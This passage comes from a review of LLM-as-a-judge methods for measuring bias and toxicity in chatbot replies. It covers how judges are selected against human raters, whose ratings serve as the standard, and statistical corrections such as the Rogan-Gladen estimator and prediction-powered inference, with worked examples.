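The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and relevance. For each task, they chose a judge by its agreement with people, then checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement did as much as 31% worse than those chosen by agreement on response sets.

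The paper's main example is toxicity in online comments. In the August 2025 version, which compares eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice. Mistral Small ranked seventh but matched people's filtering decisions best, and Claude was 30% less consistent with those decisions. In the example in Guerdan's code repository for the study, the best judge is o3-mini, which ranks fourth under forced choice.

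A judge chosen in this way can also give a badly wrong rate. In a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one forced-choice measure. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo on that basis added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent texts.

The size of these effects is less certain than it sounds, because the human response sets are partly hypothetical. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people. Guerdan and colleagues therefore introduced a parameter β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the worked table, 15% of all raters picked "not biased" but accepted both labels, out of 65% who picked "not biased", so β is 0.15/0.65, or 0.23. The share who accept "biased" is then

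Ω = O + β(1 − O)

where O is now the share who picked "biased". This gives 0.35 + 0.23 × 0.65 = 0.50, as before.

They could measure β for the judges by asking each one for both kinds of answer ten times per item. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 on the fluency task alone. Nobody had asked the people for both kinds of answer, so for them they tried values across the same range. A judge that is "best" in the study is therefore best only if people would have answered in a particular way.

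Guerdan and colleagues also kept β the same for every item in a task. With β at 0.3, the formula implies that 30% of raters would accept "biased" for a reply that every rater called harmless. That share seems implausibly high for a plain refusal and too low for some borderline replies. They acknowledge that their model may overstate how alike raters are.

The general problem doesn't depend on these numbers, since the judges clearly resolved borderline items differently from one another. The remedy also needs little data, as about 100 items with both kinds of human rating were enough to estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. The expert sample in the hiring study by Dammu and colleagues is the same size. If a team has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues advise comparing the full distribution of human labels with the distribution of the judge's repeated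 answers, instead of using the majority label.

Hida and colleagues asked annotators whether the judge's label was acceptable, which is close to collecting response sets, but they asked only after showing the annotators the judge's reasons.

### Researchers, crowd workers and affected people

Anyone collecting better ratings still has to decide whose to collect. Researchers who wrote the rubric usually apply it consistently, as the experts in the hiring study did with an alpha of 0.717, but they may miss the same things it leaves out. Crowd workers, like OpenAI's 454 raters, are easier to recruit in large numbers. Their average rating is stable, but averaging can't make up for knowledge that most of them lack.

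Suppose 15% of potential crowd workers would recognise a certain insult about caste. A majority of three workers picked at random would flag it only 6% of the time, and a majority of 25 would almost never flag it. Adding workers helps correct careless errors, but it makes the majority more likely to miss an insult that most workers don't recognise.

People from the affected group are more likely to recognise such remarks. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared how disabled people, people without disabilities, toxicity classifiers and language models rated comments directed at disabled people. The classifiers gave the ableist comments an average toxicity rating of 2.46, while disabled people gave them 7.07. 2024 versions of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude also rated these comments significantly lower than disabled people did.

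The models' ratings still correlated with those of disabled people, and the two did not differ significantly on comments that weren't ableist. The models therefore seem to have detected much of the ableism but rated it as less serious than disabled people did. A team could partly correct this by lowering the score at which a comment counts as harmful, but it would need ratings from disabled people to set the new cut-off. If its only ratings came from people as lenient as the models, it would not see a need for the correction.

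Annotators can also see harm where there is little. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes a 2019 experiment on tweets in African American English. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. A judge that closely matched the annotators who didn't know the dialect would have had a high kappa while repeating their misunderstanding.

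The review also describes research from 2022, which found that annotators with stronger racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Such annotators may be attentive and consistent, so checks for carelessness wouldn't detect their bias.

### Insults that depend on the speaker

Labels for reclaimed slurs can depend heavily on missing context, because the same word may be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from anyone else. In a study covered by the same review, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) ran a popular toxicity scorer on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The scorer rated many of the drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists.

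*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) presents a dataset in which annotators judged each text twice, once assuming that the author belonged to the group and once assuming that they did not. The annotators agreed on 83% of texts under the first assumption (Cohen's kappa 0.80) and 69.5% under the second (kappa 0.60).

This gap probably arose because the annotators had different views about when an outsider may use such a word, or imagined different intentions behind it. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation because the texts were the same, and the question told annotators which group the author belonged to. Adding context to a rubric can therefore reveal disagreements as well as resolve them.

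The researchers removed 88 instances in which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none. This makes the remaining labels cleaner but also makes the test easier for a model. Leaving out difficult phrases may have made FairMT-Bench easier too.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked annotators from communities that have reclaimed a slur whether they would want a moderation model to report text containing it as hate speech. It also asked separately about text written by members and by outsiders. Attitudes varied within each community, so one member can't speak for the others. The researchers decided against guessing whether a writer was a member from a profile, location or dialect, because a wrong guess could reverse the meaning of the text.

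A chatbot belongs to no social group, so the speaker's group is hardly in doubt when a judge rates the chatbot's own replies. The speaker's group can be unclear when the judge rates users' messages or dialogue that a chatbot writes for characters.

### Groups of raters compared with models

Several studies divide raters by gender, race or age and check whose labels a model matches best. Their results are less consistent than the findings on ableism. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) tested GPT-4o and Gemini this way. The two models' labels usually correlated least with those of Black annotators, but in one dataset they correlated least with those of Asian annotators. The models' labels were closer to women's in four datasets and to men's in a fifth.

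Some of these differences also depended on which annotators and items were in the sample. In one dataset, the gap between men and women reversed direction from sample to sample. The researchers conclude that demographic identity alone does not consistently explain how well a model matches a person's labels.

This doesn't contradict the ableism study, which asked disabled people about comments directed at disabled people. Comparing all raters by race or gender combines remarks about their own group with remarks about everyone else, which will make any advantage from experience look smaller. A fairer test would compare Black and White annotators on remarks about Black people only.

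DICES is a set of conversations with a chatbot, built to preserve differences between raters. According to *DICES Dataset* (2023), the raters of its 350-conversation version answered 16 safety questions about each conversation. Five of the questions concern unfair bias, and the others cover topics such as harmful content and misinformation.

*AltRA-Test* used these ratings to test whether a model that can stand in for the whole pool can also stand in for each of 13 groups within it, defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed against the whole pool: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small Gemma-3-12B. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three all failed in the Latinx group.

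The failure of all three models is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than three separate findings because all three were compared with the same Latinx raters. If those raters were few or often disagreed with each other, any model would have been less likely to pass the test. The failure also does not show that the models miss bias against Latinx people, since the dataset covers safety in general. Repeating the test with only the five bias questions would be more informative, and the ratings for it already exist.

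### StereoTales: 23 models and a British panel

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of harm ratings. They had 23 models write short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and one situation, such as going to a job interview, and left everything else to the model. Combining 79 characteristics with 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language, or about 650,000 in all.

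Three language models then extracted the character's other attributes from each story. The team found 1,580 pairs of attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected and passed a statistical test. Some of these associations were harmless, such as old people being retired. Twelve of the 23 models disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance.

The method finds bias that a judge reading one story at a time would miss. A story about a Jewish banker may contain nothing demeaning, and the stereotype appears only in the pattern across thousands of stories.

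To decide which associations were harmful, the team recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person rated, on a five-point scale, how strongly they agreed that each of 50 associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. About eight people rated each association. The team counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4, and about 15% met that threshold. The team also put the same questions to the 23 models, three times per association.

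The average model rating and the average human rating had a moderate Spearman correlation of 0.62. Because this compares averages, it doesn't show how well any one model would do as a judge. Averaging over 23 models will have raised the correlation, and noise in the human averages, which come from only eight people each, will have lowered it.

On average, the models rated associations 0.11 points less harmful than people did. The gap was larger, at 0.13 to 0.31 points, for associations involving age, religion, immigration status, education, income, employment, political orientation, marital status, and living in a city or the countryside. The models rated associations involving gender 0.12 points more harmful than people did.

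A gap of 0.13 is hardly larger than the models' general leniency, so it is weak evidence of a particular blind spot. The larger gaps are more convincing, and the pattern remained when the team adjusted for how strict each rater was overall. The pattern was also similar across models from American, European and Chinese developers, so a panel of judges from different companies would probably not remove it.

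Education, employment and income were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful associations, so a model that checks its own stories is most lenient on subjects where strictness matters most. The differences are small in absolute terms, and a shift of 0.3 points will mainly affect associations close to the cut-off.

All of this uses the British panel as the reference, and that panel was 89.9% White. If the team assigned raters at random, about 43% of associations had only White raters, and hardly any had a majority of raters who weren't White. The panel is closer to a general crowd than to trained experts or people affected by the bias.

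Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately chose an all-British panel. They argue that raters from around the world would have brought opposing cultural assumptions, which would have polarised the ratings and weakened the signal. They accept that British raters may miss stereotypes that are harmful elsewhere, and they describe their counts of harmful associations as conservative lower bounds.

The first part of this defence is reasonable for comparing models, since the same standard applies to every model. Calling the counts lower bounds assumes that another panel would only add harms. Raters in India might recognise insults that British raters miss, but they might also find nothing remarkable in some associations that the British panel flagged. The team has published the associations, so others can have new panels rate them without generating the stories again.

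### One standard or a spread of views

Whether to use a single panel is part of a wider dispute about the role of annotators. One side wants trained experts to set a single standard, because a published bias rate needs a stable definition and a company has to decide whether a reply is acceptable. This side can also cite the annotators with racist beliefs, whose prejudice would become part of the standard for detecting prejudice if every disagreement counted as a legitimate perspective.

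The other side, often called perspectivism, treats disagreement as information that studies should keep and report. Its supporters can cite the disabled raters, whose view would disappear in a majority vote among mostly non-disabled people, and the reclaimed slurs, on which members of the same community differ. A panel of three experts has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its consensus may depend on which three people the team happened to know.

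Neither argument covers every case. Someone who doesn't recognise an insult about caste lacks knowledge, and experts are right to overrule her. The two annotators in the headscarf example both have the knowledge they need, so training them until they agree would only hide their disagreement. The labels look the same in both cases, and a team can't tell which case it has without asking annotators for their reasons.

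Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that judge models make matters worse. They use the term "ambiguity collapse" for a model's tendency to give a contested word a single meaning. A judge that returns "biased" or "not biased" makes a borderline conversation look like a clear one. Researchers also lose the difficult cases that would have made them reconsider their categories.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several judge models applied principles that Anthropic had written for its own models. In 85% of scenarios, the judges disagreed about what benefits humanity. The experimenters regarded this as inconsistency and proposed tighter rules, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that several answers are defensible. They think unanimous judges could be more troubling, because unanimity would create an illusion of consensus.

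A written rubric at least makes the choice of standard visible. Hida and colleagues, for example, use the rule that a reply which rejects a stereotype is not biased, and anyone who objects can run the judge again with a different rule. The private standards of 40 crowd workers are much harder to inspect. Guerdan and colleagues recommend specifying the task fully wherever possible, although they doubt that anyone can remove all indeterminacy from subjective concepts.

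Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept part of this. A definition can specify which of several meanings applies, but not exactly where the concept stops. A rubric may define advice as biased if it "normalizes" a stereotype, but the judge still has to decide whether the advice about the headscarf does. Its decision then appears to follow from the rubric, even though the rubric didn't settle the question.

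Language models and human annotators both turn borderline cases into clear ones when they have to choose a single label, so it is fair to object to treating either's label as final. They differ mainly in scale, because one model may apply the same unexamined tendency to a million conversations, whereas a large group of annotators would at least differ from one another.

As one remedy, Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest giving the judge several paraphrases of the same policy and sending a case to people whenever the verdicts conflict. This would catch some contested cases, though a weak judge may also change its verdict because of the wording alone. They also suggest showing the judge examples of permitted and prohibited texts and asking which group a new text resembles more. That leaves room for judgement, but people still have to choose the examples.

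A team can keep a single rubric and still report the spread. In the example with judges A and B, forced choice gives a bias rate of 20%. With response sets, the same experts could report that 20% of replies are clearly biased and that another 30% could reasonably be called biased. It is harder to rank chatbots from the second report, but readers can see how much any ranking could depend on how the team treats borderline replies.

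## How judge errors distort measured rates of bias

Even if a team settles on one standard and its experts apply it correctly, the judge will mislabel some of the conversations that no expert reads. The effect on the published rate depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of truly biased conversations that it flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves unflagged. If p is the true share of biased conversations, then

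observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Here p × sensitivity is the share of conversations the judge flags correctly, and (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) is the share it flags by mistake. The table shows the results for a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95.

| True rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 4.95% | 5.85% |
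| 2% | 1.80% | 4.90% | 6.70% |
| 30% | 27.0% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| 50% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 47.5% |

When the true rate of bias is 30%, the judge's misses and false alarms almost cancel out. At a true rate of 1%, false alarms outnumber correct flags by more than five to one, and the observed rate is nearly six times the true one. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% therefore appears only 15% more biased than one with a true rate of 1%.

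Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates true rates below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity) and understates those above it. For this judge, the threshold is one third. Bias in ordinary conversations is probably far rarer than that, so overstatement is the main risk.

High agreement in a validation study doesn't rule out a distorted rate. On a sample in which half the conversations are biased, the same judge has a kappa of 0.85, which Landis and Koch would call "almost perfect". A judge can also measure the rate correctly despite low agreement. In the invented rare-bias sample, the judge and the expert had a kappa of only 0.23, but each flagged 7% of conversations.

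In FairMT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge reported more than double the true bias rate in the dialogues where it also played the user. A specificity of roughly 0.90 is enough to explain this overstatement.

Significance tests on a judge's labels can produce false positives even when agreement is high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons with no true difference, where a sound test would report one 5% of the time. In one case with yes/no labels and a kappa of 0.81, tests on the judge's raw labels reported a difference about 37% of the time. On five-point scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. A judge with little random error gives tightly clustered scores, so even a small systematic error can look significant.

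### Errors that differ between groups or target models

If a judge's error rates are the same for all groups and chatbots, its errors shrink the measured difference in bias between two chatbots but keep them in the right order. If its error rates vary between groups or chatbots, the errors can create a difference, hide one or reverse it.

Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's replies about each of two groups are biased. The judge catches 90% of the biased replies about both, but it is stricter about group B and wrongly flags 8% of the harmless replies, compared with 2% for group A. The observed rates are

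Group A: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.4%

Group B: 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 12.1%

The chatbot treats both groups alike but appears almost twice as biased against group B. If the validation sample covers both groups equally and the team reports only their combined specificity, the result is 0.95, which doesn't reveal the problem. Error rates this far apart are realistic, since GLM-5.3-Flash showed a similar gap in Wang and Song's tests.

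The same arithmetic can show when a difference is too large for judge errors to explain. In the hiring study, GPT-4-Turbo flagged 69% of the caste conversations and 48% of the race conversations. Suppose that half of each were truly harmful and that the judge caught 90% of those. To produce the published rates, it would have to flag about 48% of the harmless caste conversations but only 6% of the harmless race conversations.

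When a judge's error rates differ between models, its labels can rank those models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark answers to exam questions with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, showed Gemma as 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Mistral Large was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers than in Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also wrongly ranked its own predecessor below Qwen, so favouritism within a model family can't explain the error.

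Using a model to decide which group a text concerns can also distort comparisons between groups. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of models that infer demographic groups from names, explains that misclassification mixes the groups and usually shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose 10% of replies about one group and 4% of replies about another are biased. If the groups are equally common and a model assigns 10% of each group's replies to the other group, the measured rates are 9.4% and 4.6%. With more than two groups and missing labels, the measured gap can be too large or too small. Labels can be missing because a model refuses to classify some names, which *Who Gets Counted?* predicts will happen more often for some groups than for others. A bias judge that declined to label some offensive conversations could cause a similar problem.

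### How many labels each group needs

To check for errors like these, a team has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately for each group. When bias is rare, specificity affects the observed rate more than sensitivity does. At a true rate of 5%, a one-point change in specificity moves the observed rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point change in sensitivity moves it by 0.05 points.

By the standard formulas, the team would need about 200 harmless conversations per group to estimate a false-alarm rate of 5% to within three percentage points. With that many, it would also have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the false-alarm rates of 2% and 8% in the example. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.90 to within ten points takes about 35 biased conversations per group. If 5% of conversations are biased, the team would need a random sample of about 700 per group to get 35 biased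 ones, or almost 5,000 expert labels for seven groups.

Most teams can't afford enough expert labels to estimate the judge's error rates in every group. Labelling a larger share of the conversations that the judge flagged costs less, and reweighting the results corrects for the uneven sampling, but the team still has to label some unflagged conversations to find the cases that the judge missed. A team with only a few hundred labels may do better to check specificity in the two groups it most wants to compare, and to report the other groups without ranking them.

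### Inverting the formula

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For an observed rate of 5.85%, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%, the true rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge has to do better than chance, flagging biased conversations more often than harmless ones.

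In practice the error rates are estimates, and a small mistake in specificity has a large effect on the corrected rate when bias is rare. In this example, the corrected rate would be 2.2% if the team estimated specificity at 0.96, but negative if they estimated it at 0.94.

A larger invented example shows how to calculate an interval. A judge labels 10,000 conversations and flags 1,300 of them, or 13%. Experts label a separate random sample of 400 from the same source, and the judge labels those too.

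| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find bias | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Experts find no bias | 20 | 348 | 368 |
| Total | 48 | 352 | 400 |

Sensitivity is 28/32 = 0.875 and specificity is 348/368 = 0.946. The corrected rate is (0.13 − 0.054) / 0.821 = 9.2%.

Its standard error has to include the uncertainty in all three estimates:

SE = √[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)

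Here r is the observed rate, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, n is the number of conversations (10,000), and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless (368) and biased (32) conversations in the expert sample. The three terms under the root are 0.000011, 0.000115 and 0.000029, so the standard error is 0.0152 and the 95% interval runs from 6.2% to 12.2%. About three quarters of the uncertainty comes from specificity. Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adjusts slightly for limited samples, which gives an interval of 6.2% to 12.5%.

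In a test on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error in each chatbot's win rate close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95 to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide to be useful for comparing chatbots with bias rates of a few per cent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether the two comments were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The specificity estimate is based on 94 pairs, of which GPT-5.4 misjudged three, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. The researchers calculated intervals by resampling whole papers, because comments on the same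 paper are related. A study that labels several replies from each dialogue needs to resample whole dialogues for the same reason.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average label on the full data and adds the average of the human label minus the judge label on a random sample. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity.

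In the same example, the experts flagged 32 of the 400 conversations and the judge flagged 48. The average human-minus-judge difference is (32 − 48)/400 = −0.04, so the corrected rate is 0.13 − 0.04 = 9.0%. The standard error is

SE = √[r(1 − r)/n + v/m]

where m is the 400 labelled conversations and v is the variance of the differences between the two labels. The judge and the experts disagreed on 24 conversations, so v = 24/400 − 0.04² = 0.058. The standard error is 0.0125, and the interval runs from 6.5% to 11.5%.

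Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. They also analyse a refinement called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight λ:

p = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the full data − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ at 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ at 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels. The best λ depends on how strongly the two sets of labels are correlated. Here it is about 0.55, which gives 0.08 + 0.55 × (0.13 − 0.12) = 8.55%.

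| Method | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | 13.0% | 12.3 to 13.7% |
| Experts' 400 labels alone | 8.0% | 5.3 to 10.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 9.2% | 6.2 to 12.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 6.5 to 11.5% |
| PPI++ | 8.5% | 6.6 to 10.5% |

The raw labels give the narrowest interval, but that interval accounts only for the number of conversations the judge labelled, not for the judge's errors. The Rogan-Gladen interval is wider than the one from the experts alone, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that even a judge that is right 95% of the time on both biased and harmless conversations improves on expert labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they assessed this way on the chatbot votes met the condition for improving on expert labels, although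 Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

PPI++ does better because it can give a poor judge less weight. In the example, it makes the 400 expert labels as informative as about 730 would be on their own. Arawjo gives a simple formula for this effective sample size:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

where N is the total number of conversations and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge not worth using below about 0.2.

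A judge adds much less to expert labels when bias is rare. If 30% of conversations are biased, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a squared correlation with the expert labels (ρ²) of 0.72. With a very large dataset of judge-labelled conversations, each expert label is then as informative as about 3.5 expert labels used without the judge. If 1% are biased, ρ² falls to 0.13 and each expert label is as informative as about 1.15. At that rate, a team would gain more from a few extra days of expert labelling than from having the judge label another million conversations.

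Some teams only need to know whether a rate exceeds a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this directly with imperfect judges, using toxicity labels and unsafe chatbot responses as examples. A company could use the same approach to test whether biased replies exceed a maximum acceptable rate.

### When the corrections fail

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled sample to be random. Suppose a team uses the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on data with a true rate of 1%, but tests it on a labelled sample in which half the conversations are biased. The judge flags 47.5% of the sample, 2.5 points below the human rate of 50%. Adding those 2.5 points to the 5.85% that the judge flags in the full data gives 8.35%, which is further from the true 1% than the uncorrected rate.

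The Rogan-Gladen estimator gives the right answer in this case, because a judge's sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many conversations are biased. Lee and colleagues found the same in simulations and prefer the estimator for this reason. It still fails if the labelled conversations are easier to judge than the rest. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the biased conversations in a test set, where the bias is blatant, but only half of those in real use, where it is covert. If 10% of real conversations are biased and specificity is 0.95, the judge flags 9.5% of them, and the corrected estimate is 5.3% instead of 10%.

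Using judge error rates measured on another target model is especially risky. In Fiedler's biology test, a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen (interval 19 to 49), although Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The correction magnified the mismatch in error rates because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval (5.9 to 23.7) did not include the true value.

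In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly. Using the same error rates for both still produced a false gap of 8.9 points between them. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore weak support for using the same rates for both models.

Small samples can hide all of the judge's errors. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition that a study compares, and never fewer than 15. If 1% of conversations are biased, a random sample of 30 contains no biased conversation about three times out of four. The judge may then agree with the experts on all 30, which leaves the method with no errors to correct. When agreement is perfect, Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to each condition, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing that they were added. The invented items prevent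 an unrealistically narrow interval, but they can't replace real examples of bias.

Both methods also assume that the human labels are correct. If the experts overlook an insult about caste, the correction moves the judge's rate towards their mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study of response sets, points out that prediction-powered inference inherits any problems in how researchers collect and combine human ratings. In the example with judges A and B, a correction based on forced choices could produce a narrow interval around 20% without showing that 30% of replies were borderline.

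### What authors now have to report

Recent guidelines ask authors to publish much of the information that these calculations need.

| What to report | Who asks for it |
|---|---|
| The judge's exact version and full prompt | *LLJ Cards*, Arawjo |
| Separate data for tuning the judge and for testing it | Arawjo |
| How the team chose the items for human labelling | Arawjo |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with intervals | Fiedler |
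| Differences in judge quality between target models | Fiedler |
| Agreement for each condition and measure | Arawjo |
| Results broken down as well as combined | *LLJ Cards* |
| Whether and how the authors corrected the rate | Arawjo, Fiedler |

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni et al., September 2026) covers the most topics, with 45 questions on five cards. Besides technical details, the questions address whose values the criteria reflect, what harm a wrong result could cause, whether an open alternative to a proprietary judge exists, how often a judge in regular use needs to be re-evaluated, and whether researchers should be measuring the concept at all.

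Their advice on test data, however, conflicts with what the corrections require. They recommend using one dataset both to improve the judge and to assess its validity. Arawjo insists on separate data, and says that even informally changing the prompt after reading the disagreements violates this rule. The hiring study would not meet his requirement, because its prompt was chosen using the test conversations. The mixture of random and deliberately hard cases in *LLJ Cards* is useful for finding weaknesses, but a team can't use it directly for prediction-powered inference. The simplest solution is to tune the judge on the mixed set, freeze its version and prompt, and then have experts label a new random sample.

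None of these guidelines explicitly requires agreement figures for each social group. *LLJ Cards* asks for results that aren't aggregated, which suggests reporting agreement by group, and Arawjo's rule covers groups when they are the conditions a study compares. A study that publishes different bias rates for different groups has good reason to report the judge's errors for each group as well.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues point out that judges often follow their own interpretation of a criterion and confuse one criterion with another. This would distort separate rates for categories such as disparagement and competence threat, even if the overall rate were correct. They also found that three studies used the same human ratings of summary fluency but gave their judges different definitions or scales from those the human raters used. An apparent judge error may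 then reflect the different instructions, so researchers need to publish the annotators' guidelines alongside the judge's prompt.
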